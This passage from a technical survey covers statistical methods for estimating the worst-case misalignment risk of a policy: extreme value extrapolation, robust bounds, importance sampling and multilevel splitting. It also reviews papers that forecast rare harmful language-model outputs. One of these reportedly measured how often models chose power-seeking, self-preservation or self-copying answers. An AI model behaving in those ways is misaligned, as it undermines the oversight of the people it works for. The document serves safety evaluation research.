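Troop and colleagues separate two biases in the usual method. Even with the correct ξ and σ, the GPD differs from the true tail above the threshold. The estimates of ξ and σ are also biased, because the GPD is fitted to excesses that don't quite follow one. Their corrected estimator estimates how far the tail is from a power law and how quickly the difference fades (ρ in the Hill estimator's bias formula). It uses both estimates to adjust ξ and σ, calculates CVaR, and subtracts an estimate of the remaining GPD error.

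The program chose the threshold automatically. It fitted a GPD above each of 20 candidates, from the 79th to the 98th percentile, and picked one using a sequence of goodness-of-fit tests. It discarded any candidate with an estimated ξ above 0.9, because the CVaR formula divides by 1 − ξ and its result grows without bound as ξ approaches 1.

The tests used five distributions from each of three heavy-tailed families: the Burr, the Fréchet (one of the limiting distributions for maxima) and the half-t (the absolute value of a Student t variable). For each distribution, the researchers drew 1,000 samples and estimated CVaR at α = 0.998 from each sample's first 5,000 draws, first 10,000 and so on up to 50,000. The table gives six of the fifteen cases at 50,000 draws. "Error" is the root-mean-square error, and coverage is for the corrected estimator's 95% interval.

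| Distribution | ξ | True CVaR | Plug-in error | GPD error | Corrected GPD error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burr, ρ = −0.25 | 0.67 | 124.9 | 64.0 | 134.2 | 48.6 | 73% |
| Burr, ρ = −0.44 | 0.67 | 175.9 | 81.3 | 59.0 | 48.9 | 88% |
| Burr, ρ = −2.22 | 0.67 | 190.2 | 128.9 | 19.4 | 13.8 | 95% |
| Fréchet | 0.67 | 189.0 | 69.4 | 21.3 | 19.5 | 89% |
| Fréchet | 0.40 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 95% |
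| Half-t | 0.40 | 23.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 94% |

The corrected estimator had the smallest error in all fifteen cases at this sample size. At smaller sizes, it had the smallest error in all but a few cases, all with 5,000 draws. For the Fréchet distribution with ξ = 0.4, the plug-in estimator would need more than three times as many draws to match its error. Without the correction, extrapolation can be less accurate than simple averaging, as in the first row, where the uncorrected estimate averaged 236 against a true value of 125.

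The root-mean-square error doesn't show whether a method tends to underestimate, which matters for safety. In the first row, the corrected estimate averaged 89.8, which is 28% too low. For the other two Burr distributions with ρ close to zero, it was about 20% too low. The plug-in estimator was at most about 3% too low on average in these cases, though it varied much more from sample to sample. Someone comparing many policies might prefer the smaller root-mean-square error, but someone who wants an upper limit on misalignment should worry about a method that systematically underestimates the tail.

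Troop and colleagues attribute the 73% coverage to the program's high threshold for this distribution, on average the 96th percentile, which makes the parameter estimates more variable. The low average must also contribute, since an interval centred 28% too low will often miss the true value. The 96th percentile still left about 2,000 excesses, so a small sample did not cause the poor coverage.

The theory behind the correction also assumes that ξ is between 0 and 1, which regret under bounded rewards can satisfy only approximately.

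### A few hundred effective draws

A slowly mixing Markov chain of 100,000 steps may give only as much information as 200 independent draws. A threshold at the 90th percentile then leaves the equivalent of 20 independent excesses. In the Pareto test case, the standard error of ξ is 0.31, so two standard errors either way span −0.23 to 1.03. At the low end, with σ fixed, the formula gives a CVaR of 4.8, which is below the true VaR of 6.3, and at the high end the CVaR is infinite.

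*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes guarantees whose accuracy depends on the number of tail observations $k$ instead of the full sample size. When the samples come from a chain, even $k$ overstates the effective sample size, because many of the excesses may come from one visit to the tail.

In an earlier experiment with smaller samples, from 2019, Troop and colleagues estimated CVaR at α = 0.999 after every new draw, up to 5,000, from GPD, lognormal and Weibull distributions. In most settings, the extrapolated estimate had a larger root-mean-square error than the plug-in estimate at first and a smaller one later. It became closer to the true value in most runs before its root-mean-square error became smaller, which suggests that it was usually better but occasionally far too high. Troop and colleagues suspect that estimates of ξ near their limit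 of 0.9 caused the large errors.

Correlation also undermines standard error formulas and goodness-of-fit tests, which assume independent excesses. A test may reject a good threshold simply because the chain returned similar losses many times. Martins-Filho, Yao and Torero (2016), in *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall*, handle dependent financial returns by estimating the predictable mean and volatility and fitting a GPD to the residuals. Their theory requires slightly more than four finite moments, so ξ must be below 1/4, and the Pareto test case would not qualify. They also warn that GPD-based estimators normally need a bias correction for valid inference.

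With so few effective draws, extrapolation is more useful as a sensitivity analysis than as an estimate. One can calculate the CVaR for several thresholds and every ξ consistent with the data, then report the whole range. If the policy looks acceptable only when ξ is below 0.3, and higher values are also consistent with the data, the sample is not enough to establish that the policy is acceptable.

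### Forecasting rare behaviours of language models

Another way to reduce the variance is to fix ξ in advance. Setting it to zero in the Pareto test case leaves only σ to estimate, but the CVaR estimate at α = 0.99 then averages about 8.0, which is 24% too low. Whether the lower variance justifies the bias depends on how well the assumed shape fits.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a related problem. A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries before it answers millions. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. These probabilities vary across queries as losses vary across reward hypotheses, and the aim is to forecast the largest probability in a much bigger sample of queries.

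They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and can take any value. They then assume that the scores have an exponential-like tail, so that the logarithm of $P(\psi > q)$ is a straight line $aq + b$ for large $q$, with $a$ negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares. The largest of $n$ scores should be near the point exceeded with probability $1/n$, which is

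$$q = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

Converting $q$ back to a probability gives the forecast.

To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability with which any one of 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit a specific harmful response. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

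The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If 72% of these forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. The method can therefore fail badly, although many of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms.

A second set of experiments covered power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, which tells a model what role to play, and measured how often the model chose the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, versus 0.12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the evaluation set had pushed the probability above 0.5, the forecast was off by 0.14 and the baseline by 0.18.

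Jones and colleagues state several limitations. The forecast depends on only ten scores, so a different evaluation set can change it noticeably, and the set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. They tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as evaluation queries. The method also doesn't measure the uncertainty of its forecasts.

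*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries in an easier setting. Its 7,725 queries are 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. It uses a random 30% of them to predict the risk of the rest, so the target is only about twice as large as the evaluation set. The random split also puts paraphrases of nearly every request in both parts, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts would be for new kinds of requests in deployment.

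*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents to make the tail of their risk scores easier to forecast. It favours extrapolation because the main alternative, importance sampling, deliberately provokes many failures, which may be dangerous if they are severe. This objection does not apply to sampling reward hypotheses, because computing a policy's loss under a harmful hypothesis in simulation does not harm anyone.

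### Allowing for the wrong tail

To allow for error in the fitted distribution, one can take the largest CVaR over all distributions close to it. The result depends heavily on how "close" is defined. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) shows that the worst-case tail can have a different tail index from the fitted one, and Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, works out how this affects CVaR.

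The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. If the allowed distance is δ, the worst case raises the top 1 − α share of losses by δ/(1 − α) and leaves the rest unchanged. With δ = 0.1, this adds 10 to the CVaR at α = 0.99 and 100 at α = 0.999. For the exponential test distribution, the CVaR at 0.999 rises from 7.9 to 108.

A bound on the chi-squared divergence limits how much one can change the probabilities of losses that the fitted curve already allows. With δ = 0.1 in Deo's scaling, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can still rise to about one in 2,200. Far into the tail, the worst-case CVaR of an exponential distribution is roughly double its original CVaR. For a power law with ξ = 0.4, the worst-case CVaR grows as if ξ were 0.8, so it rises about sixfold rather than 2.5-fold each time the tail probability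 falls tenfold.

Deo considers both approaches too pessimistic and proposes an alternative. It keeps the sampled losses up to an intermediate level, such as the 90th percentile, and fits a power-law or lighter tail above it. It then uses a divergence that grows exponentially, which lets the probability of the one-in-a-million event rise only to about one in 80,000. Deo proves that the resulting CVaR grows at the same rate as the true one as α approaches 1. For power-law tails the proof compares logarithms, so the estimate may still be wrong by a constant factor.

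In simulations with 500 independent draws, Deo's worst-case CVaR was at or above the true value more than 95% of the time at every level tested. The lowest of 100 estimates was 25% too low, compared with more than 60% for a method that started from a normal distribution. When 10% of the draws came from a lognormal distribution instead, the estimate was at or above the true value 87% to 93% of the time for heavy-tailed data, compared with 60% to 70% for a Wasserstein method centred on the raw sample. The estimate was also at or above the full-sample CVaR in 26 of 30 windows of 200 Danish fire insurance claims.

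These results are encouraging for such small samples, but the heavy-tailed test may have been favourable. Its tail was a power law multiplied by a logarithm, which makes it look heavier near the threshold than further out. A fit near the threshold would therefore tend to overestimate ξ, which would raise coverage. A tail that looks lighter near the threshold than further out would be a harder test.

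### Hypotheses missing from the sample

Extrapolation assumes that losses beyond the sample continue the pattern of those within it, but losses under different reward hypotheses may not. Suppose losses follow the exponential test distribution over 99.9% of the posterior, and the remaining 0.1% is a separate group of hypotheses under which the loss is 100. The true CVaR at α = 0.99 is then 15.1, but without the group it would be 5.6.

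In 61% of samples of 500 independent draws, none comes from the group, and the sample is indistinguishable from one drawn from a purely exponential loss. A GPD will fit it well, the estimates of ξ will stay near zero as the threshold rises, and the extrapolated CVaR will be about 5.6. The chain that never visits a separate mode is falsely reassuring in the same way, however many steps it takes.

This does not contradict the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. If the losses in the group vary smoothly around 100, the theorem describes the tail only above thresholds of about 100, where the sample has no data. If they all equal 100 exactly, the theorem does not apply.

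The estimate can still be far off when the sample includes one member of the group. With one loss of 100 among 500 draws and a threshold at the 90th percentile, a typical fit models the two groups as a single heavy tail with ξ of about 0.56. The estimated CVaR is about 41 at α = 0.999, where the true value is 100, and nearly 150 at α = 0.9999, although no loss exceeds 100.

Deo's method offers little protection here. Under an exponential curve, a loss of 100 or more has a probability of about $10^{-44}$, and the exponential divergence can multiply this by only about 100. The Wasserstein distance, which Deo criticises for inflating the CVaR, covers this case. Moving 0.1% of the probability from typical losses up to 100 corresponds to a distance of just under 0.1, so with δ = 0.1 the worst-case CVaR at α = 0.99 is 15.6, slightly above the true 15.1. With δ = 0.01 it would be 6.6, and the sample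 gives no basis for choosing between the two values. Choosing δ amounts to guessing how much probability the missing hypotheses have and how bad they are.

A sample needs 2,995 independent draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one hypothesis from a group with probability 0.1%. Fitting a curve to the losses of other hypotheses does not reduce that number.

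## Sampling harmful hypotheses more often and reweighting them

The figure of 2,995 draws assumes that the draws come from the posterior. If they came from a distribution that gave the same group a probability of 10% instead of 0.1%, 29 draws would be enough. Importance sampling uses such a distribution, called the proposal distribution, and gives each draw a weight that corrects for the distortion. (This is different from the moves that a Markov chain proposes at each step.)

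### Weighting the draws

Let $p(R)$ be the posterior density of a reward function and $g(R)$ its density under the proposal distribution. The posterior average of any quantity $h(R)$ is

$$E_p[h] = \int h(R)\,\frac{p(R)}{g(R)}\,g(R)\,dR = E_g\!\left[\frac{p(R)}{g(R)}\,h(R)\right].$$

One can therefore draw from $g$ and multiply each result by the weight $p(R)/g(R)$. A reward function that is 100 times more probable under $g$ than under $p$ gets a weight of 1/100.

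Bayes' rule gives the posterior only up to an unknown constant. The remedy is to compute $u_i = P(D \mid R_i)P(R_i)/g(R_i)$ for each draw and divide by the total, so that the normalised weights $\bar w_i = u_i / \sum_j u_j$ add up to 1 and the constant cancels. The estimate of CVaR becomes

$$\min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^N \bar w_i\,(Z_i - t)_+ \right\}.$$

The estimate is the weighted average of the largest losses, taken in descending order until their weights add up to 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the plug-in estimator.

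In the delivery example with three reward hypotheses, suppose the proposal gives each a probability of one third. The weights are then 1.8, 1.11 and 0.09. Out of 300 draws, about 100 have the penalty of 20 for trampling, whereas sampling from the posterior would give about nine. The normalised weights of those 100 draws still add up to about 0.03, so the short route's CVaR at α = 0.9 is still about 5.4.

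The method needs a formula for both densities, at least up to a constant. This rules out ensembles of trained reward models, because nobody can calculate the density with which training produces a particular network.

### The ideal proposal

If $v$ is VaR, then CVaR is $v + E_p[(Z-v)_+]/(1-\alpha)$, so the difficult part is the average of $(Z-v)_+$. Suppose for a moment that the posterior's constant is known. Importance sampling then averages $(Z-v)_+\,p(R)/g(R)$, and its variance is zero if this product is the same for every draw. Solving for $g$ gives

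$$g^*(R) \propto p(R)\,\big(Z(R) - v\big)_+.$$

A single draw from $g^*$ would give the exact answer. But computing that draw's weight requires the normalizing constant of $g^*$, which is $E_p[(Z-v)_+]$, the quantity to be estimated. VaR is also unknown, and nobody knows which hypotheses have large losses before computing the losses.

Given a guess at VaR, a Markov chain could sample from $g^*$ without its normalising constant, but every draw would be in the tail, so the normalised weights couldn't be used to estimate the tail's posterior probability. When weights must be normalised, the best proposal for estimating the probability of a rare event puts half its draws in the event and half outside it. With that proposal, a 10% relative error takes about 400 draws, however rare the event is.

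A practical approximation is to tilt the posterior by multiplying it by a function that rises with the loss $Z$, such as $e^{\lambda Z}$. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) tilts a language model's output distribution this way and samples from it with a Markov chain. For Bayesian REX, the loss can be a policy's shortfall in return relative to a reference policy. Tilting by this shortfall adds very little computation, and each draw's unnormalised weight is $e^{-\lambda Z}$.

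Tilting works very well for the exponential test distribution. A loss above 9.21 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Estimating this probability to within 10% takes about 100 such losses, or a million plain draws. Tilting with λ = 0.89 gives an exponential distribution with mean $m$ = 9.21, and 37% of its draws exceed the threshold. A draw $z$ has weight $m e^{-z(1-1/m)}$. The variance of one draw's contribution, relative to the squared probability, is

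$$\frac{e\,m}{2 - 1/m} - 1 \approx 12.2,$$

so a 10% error takes 12.2/0.01, or about 1,200 draws. With normalised weights it takes about 1,800.

The same tilt fails for the Pareto distribution, because the average of $e^{\lambda Z}$ is infinite for every positive λ. Multiplying the density by a power of the loss works instead, because the logarithm of a Pareto loss has an exponential distribution. Tilting by $Z^{2.23}$ again takes about 1,200 draws for an event with probability 1 in 10,000. If regret is bounded, $e^{\lambda Z}$ always has a finite average, but nearly all the draws may land close to the maximum if it is far above typical losses.

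### A harmful region that the proposal misses

Suppose a delivery policy does serious harm under two kinds of reward hypothesis. Hypotheses that heavily penalize trampling flower beds have a total posterior probability of 2 in 100,000, and those that heavily penalize waking residents have 8 in 100,000. An engineer who has thought only of flower beds designs a proposal distribution that samples the trampling hypotheses half the time, the waking hypotheses one time in a million, and harmless hypotheses the rest of the time.

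In 2,000 draws, about 1,000 have a heavy trampling penalty, and there is a 99.8% chance that none has a heavy noise penalty. When none does, the estimated probability of serious harm is about 2 in 100,000, with a standard error below 5% of that estimate, but the true probability is five times as high. In the other 0.2% of runs, a single draw with a heavy noise penalty gets a weight of 80 and makes the estimate roughly 400 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates over many runs, but a single run will almost always underestimate the risk.

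Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They warn that optimising a proposal can make it worse, because the search tends to concentrate on the examples of the event that are easiest to find.

Mixing some of the posterior into the proposal limits the weights. If a share $s$ of the draws comes from the posterior, no weight can exceed $1/s$. With half the draws from the posterior, a noise hypothesis has a weight of about 2 instead of 80, so drawing one no longer ruins the estimate. But 2,000 draws still have only an 8% chance of including one. With mixing, the method is still not very reliable for harms that nobody thought of, but it is about as reliable as plain sampling.

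### How many draws a proposal needs

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a proposal μ from a target ν is the average, over draws from ν, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$D(\nu \,\|\, \mu) = E_\nu\!\left[\ln \frac{\nu(R)}{\mu(R)}\right].$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that roughly $e^{D(\nu \| \mu)}$ draws from the sampling distribution $\mu$ are necessary and sufficient for a target distribution $\nu$, provided that the logarithm of the density ratio $d\nu/d\mu$ doesn't vary too much. When the goal is a small relative error in a rare event's probability, the target is the posterior restricted to that event.

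The result can be checked for the worst 1% of losses with plain sampling. Restricting the posterior to the worst 1% multiplies its density there by 100, so the log ratio is ln 100 everywhere in the tail. The divergence is therefore also ln 100, and the theorem gives 100 draws. On average, 100 draws include one from the tail, so the estimate only starts to contain information at that sample size. A usefully accurate estimate takes about 100 times as many draws.

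| Event | Draws come from | $e^{D}$ | Draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | Posterior | 100 | 9,900 |
| Exponential loss above 9.21 | Posterior | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Exponential loss above 9.21 | Exponential with mean 9.21 | 10 | 1,200 |

The theorem's error bounds are much looser than the last column. For the worst 1%, they require a million draws to guarantee an average relative error of 10%. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the bound shrinks with the inverse fourth root of the number of draws, while the actual error in these examples shrinks with the inverse square root. The KL divergence is useful because it can be finite even when the weights have infinite variance, so it can be used to identify proposals that work better than their variance suggests.

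Divergences add up across independent directions, so a poorly chosen proposal requires many more samples when there are many reward weights. If the posterior is normal and the proposal is a normal distribution 1.5 times as wide in every direction, $e^D$ is 1.14 in one dimension and about 3,500 in 64. It is therefore better for the proposal to differ from the posterior only in the direction that raises the loss. For a policy's return in Bayesian REX, that direction is known because the return is a linear function of the weights.

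### Checking the weights

Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their theorem is of limited practical use because calculating the divergence requires knowing the target distribution. Practitioners instead look at the weights of the samples they have drawn.

The estimated standard error can be small even when the estimate is wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however bad the proposal is. In one example, they reweighted sequences of 100 fair coin flips to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and estimated the average of a function that always equals 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws, including at sample sizes where the estimate was clearly wrong.

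They suggest looking instead at the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate if this share is below, say, 1%. They also give a case in which this check fails to detect that the sample is too small. One point has about half of the target's probability, but the proposal draws it only once in $M$ draws on average. Until the sample size approaches $M$, the sample usually misses this point, so all the weights are equal and the estimate is accepted.

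One measure of effective sample size for weighted draws is $(\sum u_i)^2 / \sum u_i^2$, which equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version based on the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. In the example with flower beds and noise, both versions usually give an effective sample size of about 1,000 from 2,000 draws, which looks adequate.

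Aki Vehtari and colleagues introduced Pareto smoothing in 2015. It fits a GPD, the curve used earlier for extrapolating losses, to the largest weights. With 2,000 draws, it uses the top 134. It then replaces those weights with the expected values of sorted draws from the fitted curve, which reduces the influence of any single draw but adds a small bias.

The fitted tail index of the weights, $\hat k$, also helps diagnose whether the reweighted estimate is reliable. The weights have infinite variance if the true index is above 1/2, but smoothing still works reasonably well up to about 0.7. The number of draws needed grows roughly like $10^{1/(1-k)}$, which is 100 at $k$ = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and ten billion at 0.9. For a tail estimate, one should also compute $\hat k$ for the weights multiplied by $(Z-v)_+$, because the tail estimate can be unstable even when the weights are well behaved.

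A high $\hat k$ is a good way to detect a proposal that is too narrow. If both distributions are normal and the proposal's standard deviation is a fraction $s$ of the posterior's, the true index that $\hat k$ estimates is $1 - s^2$. A proposal only a quarter as wide as the posterior, like some of those from the variational method AVRIL, would give an index of 0.94, even in one dimension.

However, $\hat k$ reflects only the weights the sampler has drawn. In the flower-bed example, the largest weights are normally all equal to 2, so they don't reveal the problem. A different proposal, or a person who thinks of noise, is more likely to expose it than any statistic computed from the same draws.

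### Approaching the tail in stages

Designing a good proposal in one step requires already knowing where the harmful hypotheses are. Staged methods instead start from the posterior and use the losses found so far to decide where to sample next.

The cross-entropy method adapts the proposal distribution in rounds. It draws reward weights from a distribution in a simple family, such as a normal distribution, and computes their losses. It refits the distribution to the worst 10% or so, taking the importance weights into account, and repeats with a higher loss threshold each time. The estimate uses a fresh sample from the final proposal. A single normal distribution can cover only one harmful region well, so a mixture of several is safer.

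Multilevel splitting breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a reward function in the worst 1% must be in the worst 10%, and then in the worst tenth of that group. The method doesn't need a formula for a proposal distribution. One version for reward functions works as follows.

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior and compute the policy's loss under each.
2. Set a level at the 90th percentile of these losses and keep only the reward functions above it.
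3. From each survivor, run nine steps of a Markov chain that follows the usual acceptance rule but also rejects any reward function with a loss below the level. This restores the population to N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new losses.

After two rounds, the population is a sample from the worst 1% of the posterior. The level reached estimates VaR at 0.99, and the population's average loss estimates CVaR. After four rounds, the population is a sample from the worst 0.01%.

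| Draws for a 5% standard error of CVaR at 0.99 | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,500 | 38,000 |
| Splitting | 680 | 4,100 |
| Reweighting draws from a tilted posterior | 90 | 400 |

The tilts in the last row are $e^{0.82Z}$ for the exponential and $Z^2$ for the Pareto. All the figures come from large-sample formulas and assume independent draws. Splitting is less efficient than a well-chosen tilt, but it doesn't require the user to know the shape of the tail.

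Sequential Monte Carlo replaces the sharp cutoffs with gradual tilting. It raises λ from zero in small steps. At each step, it weights each reward function by $e^{(\lambda_{\text{new}} - \lambda_{\text{old}})Z}$, copies reward functions in proportion to their weights, and moves the copies with a Markov chain. The product of the average weights from all the steps estimates the ratio of the tilted distribution's normalizing constant to the posterior's. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes splitting as a form of the same algorithm with a hard cutoff instead of a smooth one.

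*Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) is probably the closest existing work to using splitting on reward hypotheses. It uses splitting on a Bayesian posterior over causal models to find models in which one variable has an extreme effect on another, just as a safety assessment is meant to find reward functions under which a policy has an extreme loss.

Using regret as the loss makes splitting harder in two ways. First, the algorithm must solve a planning problem to compute the loss at every chain step, including steps it then rejects. Second, many hypotheses may have exactly zero regret. In the original delivery example, the short route has zero regret under 97% of the posterior, so the 90th percentile is zero, and a rule that keeps losses at or above that level keeps every hypothesis. The algorithm must instead keep only the hypotheses with positive losses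 and record their share of the population.

Splitting also depends on a path of gradually rising losses. The separate group described earlier has a posterior probability of 0.1% and a loss of 100. If the first 1,000 draws include a member of this group, which happens 63% of the time, splitting will copy it and explore around it. If they don't, and the chain cannot cross to the group, later rounds will explore only the tail of the other hypotheses. Splitting can therefore still miss modes, and a larger first population helps more than extra rounds.

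### Tests on language models

Most of the recent experiments use these methods to estimate how often a language model does something unusual. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) sampled inputs to three small models, with one, two and four layers, to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top prediction. For each model and each of eight input distributions, they tested 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities from about four billion random inputs, but limited each method to about 65,000 model runs.

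Their two importance samplers favoured inputs that raised the target token's score. One adjusted each position in the input separately, and the other used a Markov chain to change the input as a whole. Both were more accurate than methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations, and all but the simplest of those activation methods clearly improved on plain sampling. The Markov chain sampler did better than the other sampler on larger models, where interactions between tokens probably matter more.

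The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out a limit of any method based on search. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, it is infeasible to find an input that gives a particular output, even though the probability of that output is easy to work out by treating the hash as random.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* keeps the query fixed and samples the model's responses. Its proposal is an unsafe version of the same model, made by adding a vector to the internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. The cross-entropy method sets the strength of this change, how much of the original model to mix in, and when to switch back to the original partway through a response. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were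 enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

The evidence is weaker at the low end of this range because the reference value for each harmful query came from 10,000 plain samples. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears once on average in that many samples, and 37% of the time it doesn't appear at all. Agreement across many queries is reassuring, but the reference value for any single query at that probability is very rough.

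Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish separately. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often and limits how far the copy moves from the original. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation for training. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, a 120-million-parameter model, estimates for events below one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the correct probability in 95% of repeated runs. That is impressive for such rare events, but it still allows an estimate to be too low by that factor.

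Yang and colleagues also disagree with Dorman and colleagues about Markov chains that edit text. Dorman and colleagues report a 100-million-fold improvement over direct sampling, using scores such as a readability index to guide the chain. Yang and colleagues found that the same approach produced no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. They blame small local edits, which rarely reach isolated groups of texts. A chain can climb a smooth score such as readability step by step, so both results may be right for the kinds of events they cover.

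Several 2026 papers use splitting or sequential methods. For example, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to prompts, keeping the worst 10% of 1,000 prompts at each level. With 3,700 evaluations, they estimated that about 1 in 3,000 prompts from their test distribution made Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate at least 20,000 tokens. In four comparisons on more frequent events, the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. Changing the small model that generated the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, because it changed the prompt distribution and therefore the probability being estimated.

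*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its inputs. This produces fewer estimates of exactly zero, which are common when an input search finds no example. But the method samples from a curve fitted to the activations, so any error in that curve affects its estimates. Another method that tends to overestimate did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety assessment might.

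*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applied twisted sequential Monte Carlo to text, where it steers partly written responses according to how they are likely to end. In August 2026, Zixuan Liu and colleagues combined it with multiple levels in *Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models*. The steering usually has to be learned in such methods, and Yang and colleagues note that the 2024 version needs examples of the rare event for training.

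*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this extra training. The method pauses generation at intervals, groups partial responses by how likely they seem to lead to the event, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Each group keeps its original total weight, so a poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but still correct on average.

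### From text to reward functions

These experiments all vary a model's inputs or outputs under a fixed definition of harm, so none of them samples reward hypotheses. Estimating worst-case misalignment means varying the reward function while keeping the policy fixed. A sampler would therefore draw reward weights, and the policy's loss would replace the judge that labels a response as harmful.

The weights would change too. The experiments on outputs can use $p/g$ directly because a language model gives the exact probability of any response. A posterior over reward functions needs normalised weights, and mixing it with a tilted version requires estimating the ratio of their normalising constants, which sequential Monte Carlo can do. The goal would also be to estimate an average loss instead of the probability of a yes-or-no event, so a few hypotheses with very large losses could matter more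 than many just above the threshold.

Some methods for sampling harmful text would not carry over to reward functions. Weighted ensemble sampling relies on text being generated one token at a time, and a reward function has no partly written stage, although the levels in splitting play a similar role. Training a proposal distribution on examples of harm would require reward functions already known to be harmful.

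In other ways the problem is easier, because Bayesian REX has 64 continuous weights instead of a vast number of possible texts, and finding the direction that raises the loss takes no training. Before relying on a tilted chain at higher values of α, researchers could compare it with a very long ordinary chain at α = 0.99, where both can produce enough tail draws.

The tilt has to be chosen for a particular policy. Liu and colleagues found that proposal-based methods may fail when the definition of the rare event changes after sampling. Similarly, a sample tilted toward hypotheses that are bad for the short route may include almost none that are bad for the long one.

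## Choosing a policy with the same samples

The estimates so far are for a policy chosen before the reward hypotheses were drawn. Developers can also use the hypotheses to choose a policy, by scoring many candidates on one sample and keeping the one with the smallest CVaR. The sample then underestimates the chosen policy's CVaR, because the search favours policies whose worst hypotheses happen to be missing from it.

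### The best-looking of many policies

If the losses of 100 policies all follow the exponential test distribution, each policy has a true CVaR of 5.61 at α = 0.99. With 2,000 independent draws, each estimate has a standard error of 0.32. If the errors are independent across policies and roughly normal, the smallest of the 100 estimates is on average 2.5 standard errors too low. The policy that looks best therefore has an estimated CVaR of about 4.8, 0.8 below its true value, although it is no better than the other 99. For a fixed policy, the plug-in estimator's bias at this sample size was only 0.025.

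The direction of the error does not depend on these assumptions. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the smallest sample CVaR, then

$$E\big[\hat{C}_N(\hat\pi)\big] \le \min_\pi \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) \le E\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first inequality holds for the same reason that the plug-in estimator is biased low, except that the minimum is now taken over policies as well as thresholds. The second holds because no choice can beat the best policy. This optimism is often called the *winner's curse*, and *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) analyses it for policies evaluated with the same estimated model that produced them.

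The selection effect is smaller when the candidates' errors are positively correlated. Candidates scored on the same hypotheses usually have such errors, since a sample with too few harsh hypotheses makes every candidate look better than it is. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the shared part shifts all the estimates equally and cannot affect the choice, so the selection effect is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At ρ = 0.9, this reduces it from 0.8 to 0.25. The shared error remains, with a standard deviation of 0.30, but selection does not bias it.

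The effect is much worse when policies fail under different hypotheses. Suppose each of 100 policies has its own harmful group of hypotheses, with a posterior probability of 0.1% and a loss of 100, and its other losses are exponentially distributed. Every policy then has a true CVaR of 15.1. A sample of 2,000 draws misses any particular group with probability 13.5%, so for a policy fixed in advance, it usually includes at least one draw from the harmful group. But the sample misses an average of about 13.5 of the 100 groups, and the policy with the lowest estimated CVaR is almost certain to be one whose group was missed. Its estimated CVaR is about 5.

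### BROIL: optimising over every policy at once

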